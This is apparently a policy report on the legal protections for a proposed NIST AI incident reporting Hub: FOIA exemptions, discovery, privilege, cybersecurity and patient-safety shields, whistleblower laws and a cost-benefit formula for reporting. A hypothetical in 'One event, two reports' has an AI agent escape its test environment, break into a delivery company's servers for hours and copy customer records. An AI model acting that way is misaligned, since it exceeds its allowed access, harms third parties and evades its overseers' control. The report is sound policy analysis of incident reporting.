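Legal protection for the contributing company's name is also uncertain. In 2015 a court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the identities of companies in a pilot security programme because disclosure could affect them commercially. The D.C. Circuit found similar reasoning insufficient in 2023, when it ruled that the Justice Department had not shown in enough detail how some contractors' names were commercial. So the contributor's identity, which the memos most explicitly offer to protect, is one of the less secure secrets under current law.

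Even a successful claim may protect only part of a file. Agencies must release any non-exempt part they can reasonably separate from the rest, as Varadarajan (2024) notes in the *Michigan Law Review Online*. NIST might black out the model's architecture but release the date and a description of the harm, which could be enough to identify one developer among five. NIST would also have to show that it could foresee harm from releasing each part it withheld. The Hub's best argument is that disclosure can harm a company and so dissuade others from submitting similar information, which courts in Washington accept.

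People outside companies would get less from Exemption 4. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1974 that a noncommercial scientist's research design was not commercial information, so an academic who reports a flaw in a model may not be able to rely on it. Exemption 6, for personal privacy, might protect the name of a rejected tenant, but not the tenant's account of what the screening company did. (An employee's identity needs further protection of its own.)

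Exemption 3 avoids most of these problems. It covers information that another federal statute protects from disclosure, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion to release the information, sets particular criteria for withholding it, or refers to particular types of information. Any such statute passed since late 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 expressly. Congress could therefore protect every Hub report, commercial or not, with a few lines of legislation, but it would need to draft them carefully. In the food stamp case, the Department of Agriculture first relied on Exemption 3 and won at trial, but an appeals court decided that the statute the department cited did not cover the amounts.

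### What NIST could promise today

Without new legislation, NIST could put a written assurance on the Hub's form and back it with a regulation. It could promise to tell a company about a records request before releasing anything, giving the company time to object or sue. The Trade Secrets Act provides some further protection by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain confidential business information without legal authority.

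NIST could also collect fewer records. FOIA covers only records an agency has. If an analyst watched a company's engineer scroll through a log but took no copy, people could request only the analyst's notes. But other staff could not check the log later, and the company might delete it.

Hiding the existence of a report is harder. An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a record only if the answer would reveal exempt information. If someone requested every report from a named developer, NIST would have to argue that the fact of reporting was itself confidential commercial information, and that argument looks weak after the 2023 decision.

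NIST could not promise that a court would accept its reading of Exemption 4, or that an entire report would stay secret. FOIA's exemptions also don't authorize NIST to withhold anything from Congress. Only a statute could exempt reports from FOIA entirely, keep them out of private lawsuits, or limit how other agencies use them. A company's lawyers would probably tell it to send NIST the facts that would be least damaging if made public, which are unlikely to be the most useful.

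### When someone sues

In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Neither a FOIA exemption nor a promise of confidentiality blocks it. A family suing over a chatbot's advice can ask the developer for everything the company sent to the Hub about similar conversations. The judge can order the family's lawyers not to publish the documents, but the lawyers will still have them. The lawyers could also seek a copy from NIST.

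Plaintiffs can get most of the facts without the report, by demanding the company's logs and questioning its engineers. The report adds a dated statement, in the company's own words, that it knew about the problem. If the same problem later harms someone else, that statement could determine whether a court finds the company reckless.

A privilege is a legal right to withhold evidence, and courts have been reluctant to create one for safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a shipping company's routine pre-accident safety reviews from disclosure. It reasoned that companies have many reasons to carry out such reviews, so the risk of disclosure rarely stops them. This may well be true of internal reviews, but the argument is weaker for results volunteered to an outside body, since a company can do the review and not send them.

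Courts have disagreed even about whether aviation's voluntary reports are protected from discovery in lawsuits. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge in Florida recognised a limited privilege for reports that pilots had filed under the Aviation Safety Action Program. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, another federal judge refused to, noting that Congress had protected such reports from public release but not from discovery. An AI developer could not know in advance whether a court would protect its reports.

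A company could also lose attorney-client privilege by reporting. The privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer to obtain legal advice, and a company that voluntarily shows them to an outsider generally waives it. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency that has promised secrecy, though the Eighth Circuit is the main exception. Qwest, a telephone company, gave federal investigators about 220,000 pages of protected documents under confidentiality agreements, and in 2006 the Tenth Circuit refused to shield those pages from investors suing the company. Under a federal rule of evidence, the waiver normally covers only what the company disclosed, but it extends to related documents if the company waived the privilege intentionally and fairness requires including them.

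A careful company can avoid most of this by having engineers write a fresh account of the facts and leaving out its lawyers' analysis. The Hub could put this instruction on its form. But the Hub would then not receive the lawyers' investigation, which may contain the best explanation of why the incident happened.

### The self-test privilege in lending

The Hub could conflict with existing protections, such as a privilege in US lending law designed to encourage companies to look for their own discrimination. Congress added this privilege to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1996, and the detailed rules are in section 1002.15 of Regulation B, which implements the Act.

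A self-test must be voluntary, and the lender must design and use it specifically to check its compliance with the Act. The test must also produce information that nobody could derive from existing loan files. Sending actors of different races into a branch to ask for the same loan would count, but a statistical analysis of past decisions would not. If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege. In return, neither a government agency nor a credit applicant can obtain or use the results to prove a violation. They can use the results only to set a penalty or remedy after a violation has been proved or admitted.

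Suppose a bank wants to check an AI credit model. The bank invents 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for details associated with race, and runs them through the model. The model approves 70% of one group and 61% of the other. Because these applications were not already in the bank's files, the exercise would probably qualify as a self-test. The bank corrects the model and considers telling the Hub, since other banks may have bought the same model.

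Under paragraph (d)(2) of the regulation, the privilege ends if the lender voluntarily discloses any part of the results "to an applicant or government agency or to the public". NIST is a government agency, and the paragraph has no exception for confidential disclosures or for agencies that don't regulate lenders. A bank's lawyer would be unlikely to recommend reporting the 70% and 61%, because the bank would lose the privilege for the test and rejected applicants could demand the full results in a discrimination suit.

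The same paragraph also covers disclosure by "a person with lawful access" to the results, which could include the model's vendor or an employee. If one of them reported the test to the Hub, the bank might lose its privilege without having chosen to disclose the results.

The privilege has never covered the fact that a lender ran a self-test, or the test's method, scope and dates, so the bank could probably write a new description of its 1,000 pairs and send it to the Hub without the results. Other banks could then run the same test on their own models, although they would not know that the first bank had found anything.

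NIST can't fix this with a promise, because the forfeiture is in the Act as well as the regulation. Under banking law, anyone who submits privileged information to a bank supervisor in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else, and a Hub statute could include a similar clause that explicitly covers self-tests. The conflict arises only in lending, because tenant-screening and hiring companies have no equivalent federal privilege to lose.

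### Three existing shields

Congress has protected voluntary reports in other fields through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals and doctors report medical errors to specialist organisations. NIST already investigates building failures under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002.

| | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Patient safety law (2005) | NIST building-failure law (2002) |
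|---|---|---|---|
| Information protected | Descriptions of cyber threats and vulnerabilities, and defensive measures | Reports and analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation, but not medical records | Voluntary safety information not directly related to the failure under investigation |
| Who receives it | Federal agencies and other companies | Organisations listed by the health department, excluding regulators | NIST and its investigation teams |
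| Public records | Exempt from federal and state disclosure laws | Exempt from FOIA | NIST must withhold it if the director finds that disclosure would discourage such information |
| Discovery and evidence | No general bar | Barred, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases | No bar on submissions, but nobody can use NIST's own report in a suit for damages |
| Existing privileges | Sharing with the government does not waive them | The new privilege generally survives disclosure | No provision |
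| Liability | No suits over properly sharing information | No immunity for the medical error | No provision |
| Government use | Limited, including a bar on most regulatory use | Barred from most proceedings | No provision |
| Expiry | Temporary | Permanent | Permanent |

The 2015 Act would suit some of the Hub's cybersecurity reports. A description of a new way to break a model's safeguards might well count as information about a cybersecurity threat, but a biased screening score or a tester's finding that a model can help with a biological weapon would not. To receive the Act's liability protection when they share with the government, companies generally have to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a report sent only to NIST might not be protected. The protection also covers only the act of sharing, so a customer harmed by a breach could still sue over the breach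 itself.

The patient safety law gives the strongest protection against lawsuits, and it sensibly distinguishes reports from records. A hospital can analyse an error candidly for a patient safety organisation, while the injured patient can still obtain the medical record and question the staff. That distinction is harder to apply when one document serves two purposes. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the federal law to withhold records of adverse incidents that Florida law required it to create or maintain. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they sent the Hub a document that a state also required.

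NIST's building law is much weaker, but it gives the agency experience with a similar promise of confidentiality. The law protects information that a builder volunteers about a different safety problem, but not information directly related to the collapse under investigation. An equivalent rule for AI would keep a developer's near misses confidential and allow the facts of a serious incident to be disclosed. Protection under the building law also depends on a finding by the director, so a company could not be sure of it when sending the information.

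None of the three would be enough for the Hub. A better statute would combine the patient safety law's bar on discovery with the 2015 Act's rule on privileges, and cover discrimination and dangerous capabilities as well as security. The discovery bar could follow the 2022 law behind CISA's mandatory reporting programme, which protects the report and documents created solely to prepare it, but not a company's ordinary logs.

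Such a statute should also be permanent. The 2015 Act had lapsed "a handful of times" in two years and was due to expire again on 11 December 2026 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). On 9 December the House voted 344 to 74 for a bill to fund the government until 19 March (Santaliz, 2026, *House passes bill to avert government shutdown*). That bill included a short extension of the Act. But the Senate postponed a procedural vote on its own version the same day (Heckman, 2026, *House passes stopgap spending bill to avert government shutdown*), so two days before the deadline companies still didn't know whether the protections would continue.

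The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a longer renewal, and industry groups want the liability protections to run until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups cited AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that he insisted on including a provision about speech.

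The Act still protects information that companies shared before it expired, but a lapse gives lawyers a reason to hold back new reports. If the Hub's protections had a similar expiry date, a developer that found a flaw during a lapse might not report it until Congress renewed them.

### The case for publicity

Keeping a report confidential can harm the people the incident affected. Suppose a screening company tells the Hub in confidence that its score has wrongly rejected 400 tenants. Under the federal Fair Housing Act, a tenant generally has two years to sue. If the Hub says nothing and the company quietly corrects the score, many of the 400 may never learn why they were turned down, and some will learn too late to sue, even though the company received credit for its candour.

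Confidentiality hurts researchers too, because they can't check the Hub's conclusions without the evidence. Confidential reports may also replace public ones. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in 1991 that about 12 times in two years, the NRC had not issued its own notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. Plant operators knew about these problems, but the public couldn't read INPO's alerts as it could the NRC's notices. AI companies that now publish accounts of their incidents could likewise start sending them only to the Hub.

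The claim that companies won't report without secrecy is also hard to prove, because nobody can easily produce the reports that companies would have withheld. The NRC and INPO spent years trying to show that disclosure would make safety reports worse, and appeal panels twice found their evidence insufficient. The claim is still quite plausible given the incentives of a company facing lawsuits, but the difficulty of proving it is a reason to keep no more information confidential than necessary.

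The usual reply is that the Hub can publish summaries. NASA does this for aviation, and Croxton and colleagues wanted the Hub to share as much data as possible. Summaries would work well for researchers who want to know which kinds of failure are becoming common, and for developers who want to avoid them. They could support public trust if the Hub published them on a fixed schedule, even when the news was bad for NIST or a large company. The NRC's missing notices suggest that the law should require the Hub to keep to that schedule.

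Summaries would do little for the 400 tenants. A tenant who read that "a screening company corrected a scoring error" wouldn't know to call a lawyer, and a summary detailed enough to make that clear would identify the company. Congress could make the shield conditional on the company notifying the people it knows it has harmed. Some companies would then decide not to report, so the condition should apply only to harm that has already happened to identifiable people. Developers could then still report near misses and dangerous test results with full confidentiality.

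## Protecting employees who report

A company that reports to the Hub decides what to disclose and when, but an employee who reports may be disclosing something the company decided to keep quiet. The employee therefore needs protection mainly from the company, whereas the company needs it from regulators, plaintiffs and rivals.

Croxton and colleagues wanted to spare companies retribution for incidents they reported voluntarily, "in contrast to whistleblower cases". This distinction is hard to apply when a company and its employee report the same event. A company that suspects an employee is about to report to the Hub has a reason to report first. If the law rewards companies for doing so, it must also ensure that their reports are honest.

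### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

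A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals no secrets. A private report to a government agency could breach either, depending on the wording, and an employee might have to pay a lawyer to find out.

The Hub memo appeared the same month as the letter and cited the OpenAI agreements as a reason for protecting employees. Robusto later asked for "right to warn" protections that also covered former employees. A company can still sue people who have left, withhold their equity or warn other employers about them.

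Croxton and colleagues suggested SB 1047, a California bill then before the legislature, as a model. They described it as forbidding employers from preventing the disclosure of an AI incident to an appropriate government agent, or from retaliating for it. The ban on preventing disclosure covers contracts, while the ban on retaliation applies after a disclosure has been made.

The bill itself was narrower. It would have protected employees who told the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the bill's rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Employees who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for an injunction. The bill probably would not have protected an engineer who reported a discriminatory hiring model, or one who wrote to NIST. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

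### One state law and two federal proposals

California tried again with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. A year later, a House Armed Services subcommittee drafted a reporting programme for the Department of Defense as section 1501 of the annual defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

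| | SB 53's special protection (law) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Defence programme (May 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of developers of the largest models, if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors, in any industry | Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors |
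| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI | AI incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, "a federal authority", a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act on it | An official chosen by the Secretary of Defense |
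| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, injunctions and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs | None specified |
| Does it protect a report to NIST? | Probably | Probably not | No |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or evading its developer's control. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that people will be discouraged from speaking because such figures are very hard to estimate for a new kind of risk. A safety engineer's fear that a model might kill 20 people would not meet the threshold, although New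 York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

Employees outside the safety team can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct to any government agency. SB 53 makes this protection more useful by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Failing to report one is now illegal, so the general law protects any employee who reports the failure to a government agency.

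SB 53 does not protect contractors who report. An earlier version of the bill did, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed their removal among the late amendments. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and test them for dangerous capabilities, so some of the people most likely to see a near miss are unprotected. The state's penalty for retaliation is also small, at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee would be a much stronger deterrent.

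The federal bill is broader in most ways. It covers contractors, and it would void any agreement that waived an employee's rights under it or forced disputes into arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far, mainly because it protects warnings about dangers that are not illegal. The bill's text is slightly narrower, because it protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger. It might not protect an engineer who told the government about a near miss if the company had caught it and fixed the cause. Such reports would be especially useful to the Hub, because other developers could copy the fix.

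The bill also covers only some reports of discrimination. An employee could report a screening model that broke the federal Fair Housing Act. But the bill's definition covers only violations of federal law, so it would leave out violations of state protections for voucher holders. An unfair score is unlikely to count as a danger to public health, public safety or national security.

The bigger problem for the Hub is that the bill's list of recipients includes regulators but not NIST. NIST isn't a regulator, so a report to it would probably fall outside the bill's protection. An employee could send a copy to a member of Congress, who is on the list, but would then lose control over who else saw it. Congress could fix this by adding the Hub by name or by using California's phrase, "a federal authority".

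Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department didn't make a final decision within 180 days. The bill's double back pay is generous for most jobs, but may be less so at an AI company, where an employee's equity can be worth far more than their salary. The bill doesn't mention equity, so a former employee in Kokotajlo's position would have to argue that the lost shares counted as damages.

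Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to the Senate's health and labour committee on the same day. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chair in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on 8 December. The June amendment and the House's plan for a defence reporting programme may not survive those negotiations.

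### The defence programme

Like the Hub, the House plan would emphasise non-punitive reporting and lessons learned, protect proprietary information, and include near misses. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls it the first of its kind and notes that many details remain vague. Unlike the Hub, the plan would require prompt reports, and it would cover only AI that the Department of Defense develops, tests, buys or uses.

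The programme's protection for reporters is much weaker than it first appears. The Secretary would have to ensure that nobody who reported in good faith faced retaliation "by the Department". An engineer at a contractor could tell the Pentagon about a faulty targeting model, and the Pentagon could not cancel the contract in revenge, but nothing in the section would stop the contractor from firing the engineer. (Other federal law protects defence contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing.)

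The protection also applies only when the Department acts "on the basis of that report alone". An official who had another reason besides the report for moving someone could arguably still move them. Under SB 53, it is enough that the report was a contributing factor. The text also gives the reporter no way to complain and no compensation. For the Hub, the parts most worth copying are the scope, which reaches subcontractors at every tier, and the inclusion of near misses.

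### When secrecy makes retaliation hard to prove

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that other employees will notice.

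The law can make retaliation easier to prove by shifting the burden of proof. Under SB 53's whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, an employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same even without the report. The federal bill borrows similar rules from the law that protects airline employees.

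But to prove retaliation, the employee must first show that the company knew, or at least suspected, that they had reported. There would be no retaliation if the Hub kept the employee's identity perfectly secret, but the company may guess it. The manager can then truthfully say that nobody told them who had reported, and the employee has no evidence of what the manager suspected.

Anonymous reporters are in a worse position, because the Hub can't confirm that they sent anything. A receipt number would help by linking the employee to a dated report, much as the strip NASA returns does for a pilot, but it would not show that the employer knew about the report.

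In a small team, a manager can easily guess who reported an incident. Suppose six engineers saw a test fail, and one of them objected at a meeting. When the Hub asks the company about that test, the manager will suspect the engineer who objected. If the company retaliates, the objection is also that engineer's best evidence, since it shows that the company knew who was worried. An engineer who had stayed silent at the meeting would be harder to identify but would have a weaker retaliation case.

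The manager might also guess wrong about who reported. The federal bill protects people only from punishment for their own actions, so an engineer fired for a colleague's report might have no claim. A Hub statute should protect anyone whose employer believes they reported, and should treat an employer's suspicion that someone reported as knowledge that they did.

SB 53 leaves a similar gap in companies' internal channels. Large developers must let safety employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, have their identity leaked, and have no claim under the section.

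If the Hub's statute kept reports out of lawsuits, as the patient safety law does, an engineer suing over retaliation might be unable to show a jury the report that led to it. The jury would need to know when the engineer sent the report and see enough of it to decide whether the law protected it. The simplest solution is to let reporters waive secrecy for their own reports and have the Hub certify a copy. A judge could remove technical details before the jury sees it.

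An employee who seeks a remedy has to give up anonymity. The federal bill would require the Labor Department to notify everyone named in a complaint, including the employer. The Hub should explain this on its form, because employees may expect both anonymity and compensation when they can probably get only one.

### One event, two reports

Suppose a developer in California is testing an AI agent that runs on an unreleased model. On 1 March the agent leaves its test environment and enters the servers of a delivery company. The developer reports this to the Hub on 8 March. One of the developer's engineers, who doesn't know about that report, sends a confidential one on 10 March.

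| | The developer's report | The engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the delivery company's servers | Under an hour | 19 hours |
| Detection | A monitor caught the agent and stopped it | A monitor raised an alarm in the first hour, and a manager let the test continue |
| Harm | None known | The agent copied customer records |
| Has anyone told the delivery company? | "In progress" | No |

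Both accounts could be honest. The developer's lawyers may have asked the manager, who remembered only one connection, and the engineer may not know that somebody phoned the delivery company that morning.

Hub staff would first have to recognise that both reports describe the same event. They should link the reports without merging them, because a merged record could lose the disagreement, which is the most informative part. They would also have to keep the engineer's report from the developer. This is hard because the developer could receive the redacted reports sent to contributors, and would immediately recognise its own test. The Hub therefore needs a rule that no employee's report goes to the contributors' tier in any form the employer could recognise. In practice, the Hub may have to wait until it can publish a lesson drawn from several companies.

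The system's staff then need to check the facts, and the developer's own report gives them an innocent reason to ask questions. They can send the standard follow-up form. If they sent it only after receiving a tip, the developer could infer that somebody had talked, so they should also send it to some companies about which they have received no tip. They can also ask the delivery company for its logs, and should warn it at once that an agent may have copied its records. The developer has already admitted the intrusion, so the warning need not mention the engineer.

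If the developer had not reported the incident itself, it would have known from almost any question about 1 March that an employee had. Staff would therefore have needed the engineer's permission before contacting the company, and would have had to accept a refusal unless somebody was in immediate danger.

Suppose the delivery company's logs show 19 hours of activity. The developer volunteered the incident, so under the memos' approach it should not face retribution, but the engineer's account shows that its report left out the worst part. Giving the developer immunity for the whole event would let companies protect themselves by sending an incomplete report whenever they feared a whistleblower. But if developers lost protection over any error, no lawyer would allow a report until the investigation was over, and the Hub would lose early warnings.

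A better rule would protect what the developer disclosed, give the developer a fixed period to correct honest mistakes, and withdraw protection if it deliberately hid something important. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important is already a crime, and a Hub statute should not create an exception.

The developer might also argue that nobody can now use the facts because its sealed report covers them. The Hub would need the patient safety law's distinction between reports and records, and an explicit rule that facts remain usable if they come from another source, including an employee who witnessed them. Otherwise, the developer's report of 8 March could prevent anyone from using the same facts in the engineer's report of 10 March.

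On 2 April the developer dismisses the engineer in what it calls a restructuring. The engineer has a receipt dated 10 March, and colleagues remember a manager asking on 20 March who had been talking to the government. That may be enough to show suspicion, but it would not help if the law didn't protect the report.

Under SB 53, a safety engineer could report to NIST, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the agent endangered more than 50 people or risked more than $1 billion in damage. The agent's nineteen hours in a delivery company's computers might not support that belief. The engineer also could not easily claim to have reported an illegal failure to notify the state, since California officials had said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. If the engineer were a contractor, SB 53 would not apply.

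The federal bill would fit the facts better. A manager who ignored an alarm for 18 hours could well have failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. But the claim could still fail because the engineer sent the report to NIST rather than a regulator. An engineer who had sent the same report to Congress would have a much stronger case. Until Congress changed the list of recipients, the Hub would have to warn employees before they submitted a report that the bill might not protect them.

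### What employers object to

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because an engineer who describes a failure may also describe the model's design, and a stolen report would be valuable to a rival. Both SB 53 and the federal bill limit this risk by protecting disclosures to government bodies and to people inside the company, but not to journalists or competitors. The Hub can reduce it further by asking only what happened, because its staff can decide whether a report is urgent without knowing how the company trained the model.

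Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover warnings about dangers that are not illegal, which the "right to warn" signatories had in mind. A Hub statute could extend it to any report that the Hub accepts, without giving employees permission to copy whole files. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure, so it might not protect an engineer who downloaded the model's code as proof.

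Employers also fear reports made in bad faith. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might send the Hub an alarming story and then claim that the dismissal was retaliation. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the federal bill as protecting people who act in good faith. If an employee turns out to be mistaken, the bill requires that their belief was reasonable. This is harder to fake than good faith because the employee has to point to facts that would have worried a sensible colleague. The bill has no specific penalty for a malicious report, but it would not protect someone who invented one.

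SB 53 explicitly allows a company to discipline or dismiss an employee for unrelated conduct, even while a court order protects that employee from retaliation. The company must prove its reason by clear and convincing evidence, which will sometimes be unfair to a manager who had a good reason but never wrote it down. That risk seems acceptable for a large AI developer, which can keep proper personnel records far more easily than an employee can prove what a manager was thinking.

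Some companies would prefer employees to raise problems internally first. This is often sensible, because the company can stop a dangerous test immediately and the Hub can't. But if internal reporting were compulsory, the company would know whom to suspect before any report reached the government. SB 53 lets employees choose where to report, and its anonymous internal channel gives them a reason to try the company first. The Hub could ask on its optional follow-up form whether the reporter had raised the problem at work and what had happened.

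## Why organisations would report voluntarily

An engineer can decide alone to write to the Hub, but a company's report needs approval from its lawyers, its communications staff and perhaps its board, who will each ask what the company gains. Croxton and colleagues expect voluntary reporting to build public trust, earn companies favour with enforcement agencies and make the whole community safer. They also suggest rewarding contributors with better access to other companies' reports. However, reporting takes staff time and could lead to lawsuits, lower the share price and help competitors. NIST could change some of these benefits and drawbacks much more than others.

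| Consideration | Effect on reporting | What NIST could change |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust | Encourages | Little, because the public does not see a confidential report |
| Favour with enforcers | Encourages | Nothing directly, because other agencies decide whom to pursue |
| Safety across the industry | Encourages | A good deal, by sending useful warnings back quickly |
| Access to others' reports | Encourages | Almost everything, because the Hub would control the database |
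| Lawsuits | Discourages | A little, by collecting fewer damaging details, but only Congress can keep reports out of court |
| Share price | Discourages | A little, by not naming the company |
| Competitors | Discourages | Something, by redacting reports before sharing them |
| Staff time | Discourages | Most of it, by keeping the form short |

Reporting confidentially does little to earn a company public trust, because only Hub staff know that it reported. The company could announce that it had reported, but then it would have to answer questions about the incident. It would gain trust mainly if the incident became public later and it could show that it had told the government at the time, so a dated receipt would be useful to companies as well as to employees.

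Reporting can make the whole industry safer, but most of that benefit goes to other companies. A developer that explains how its agent escaped bears the whole burden of the report, while its rivals get the warning. The developer benefits too if its rivals also report their incidents, or if an accident at a rival would hurt the whole industry. Nuclear operators had reason to worry about a rival's accident after Three Mile Island. AI developers may now have the same reason, since the White House responded to Anthropic's incidents in October by making a demand of every developer.

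The staff time needed to file a report may deter companies, as may the risk of a lawsuit, because they already have many reports to file. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, quotes the federal government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Of the 22 agencies that require such reports, only three accept another agency's form. NIST could limit the extra work by accepting a copy of whatever a company has already sent elsewhere. Healey also wants governments to work out which decisions a report should inform before they ask for it. The Hub would have a further reason to do this, because companies reporting voluntarily will probably skip questions that have no obvious use.

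### A simple decision rule

A rough formula combines these considerations. A company that cares only about its own losses would report an incident when:

**p × S > c + r × L − b**

- **p** is the chance that the incident comes out if the company hides it.
- **S** is the extra loss from having hidden it, on top of the loss from the incident itself.
- **c** is the cost of preparing the report and answering questions about it.
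- **r** is the chance that somebody uses the report against the company.
- **L** is the loss if they do.
- **b** is the value of the benefits, such as warnings from other contributors.

The left side is the expected cost of hiding the incident, and the right side is the expected net cost of reporting it.

The figures in this example are invented. An AI agent has damaged another firm's systems. Its developer thinks there is a 10% chance that this will come out, in which case having hidden it would cost an extra $10 million. A report would take $100,000 of staff time and bring benefits worth $200,000, but it could cost the developer $20 million if a plaintiff or an enforcement agency used it. The chance of such use is 2% with strong confidentiality and 20% with weak. The table also covers a near miss, for which exposure is less likely and both possible losses are a tenth as large.

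| | Serious incident | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of hiding | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | 1% × $1 million = $10,000 |
| Net cost of reporting, strong confidentiality | $100,000 + $400,000 − $200,000 = $300,000 | $100,000 + $40,000 − $200,000 = −$60,000 |
| Decision | Report | Report |
| Net cost of reporting, weak confidentiality | $100,000 + $4 million − $200,000 = $3.9 million | $100,000 + $400,000 − $200,000 = $300,000 |
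| Decision | Stay silent | Stay silent |

For the serious incident, the legal risk outweighs everything else. The developer stops reporting once r exceeds 5.5%, and a lawyer who has read the conflicting court decisions on privilege might well estimate it to be higher. Each percentage point of r costs the developer $200,000, as much as all the benefits of reporting combined.

Fear of exposure hardly affects whether the developer reports the near miss. With strong confidentiality, the developer reports it because the benefits exceed the costs, but would not if the benefits fell to $100,000. A shorter form or more useful feedback could therefore determine whether the Hub receives reports of near misses, but would have little effect on the reporting of serious incidents.

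The formula assumes that the company knows about the incident, but developers may have missed most of the summer's escapes. It also treats the company as a single person, but the manager whose test went wrong may lose their job over a report that helps the company. Finally, it ignores the fact that some people would warn others even if doing so cost their employer money.

The formula also omits timing, which is a more awkward problem. It compares reporting with never reporting, but a company can wait and report only when p rises sharply, for example because a journalist has started asking questions. Such a report would still help the Hub's statistics but would come too late to warn anyone.

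The formula also applies to one incident at a time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios story from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. At $100,000 each, 20,000 reports would cost $2 billion. Even at $1,000 each, they would cost $20 million, so companies would have to report incidents in batches, and the Hub would have to accept batches.

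### Evidence from cybersecurity and hospitals

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme should attract many contributors. Participants' computers exchange descriptions of cyber threats, such as internet addresses that attackers use, so each contribution takes very little effort once the software is running. A 2015 US law also protects companies from lawsuits over information they properly share.

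But the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Officials attributed the fall partly to one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The auditors also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. In an earlier audit, the inspector general had found that few participants outside the government contributed indicators of their own.

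The 93% fall is a poor measure of companies' willingness to share information, because the loss of one very large contributor could account for much of it. The audits are better evidence that legal protection and low costs are not enough. Companies will also take information without giving any. The Hub could be just as vulnerable to losing a contributor, since a handful of developers would supply most of its reports on the most capable models.

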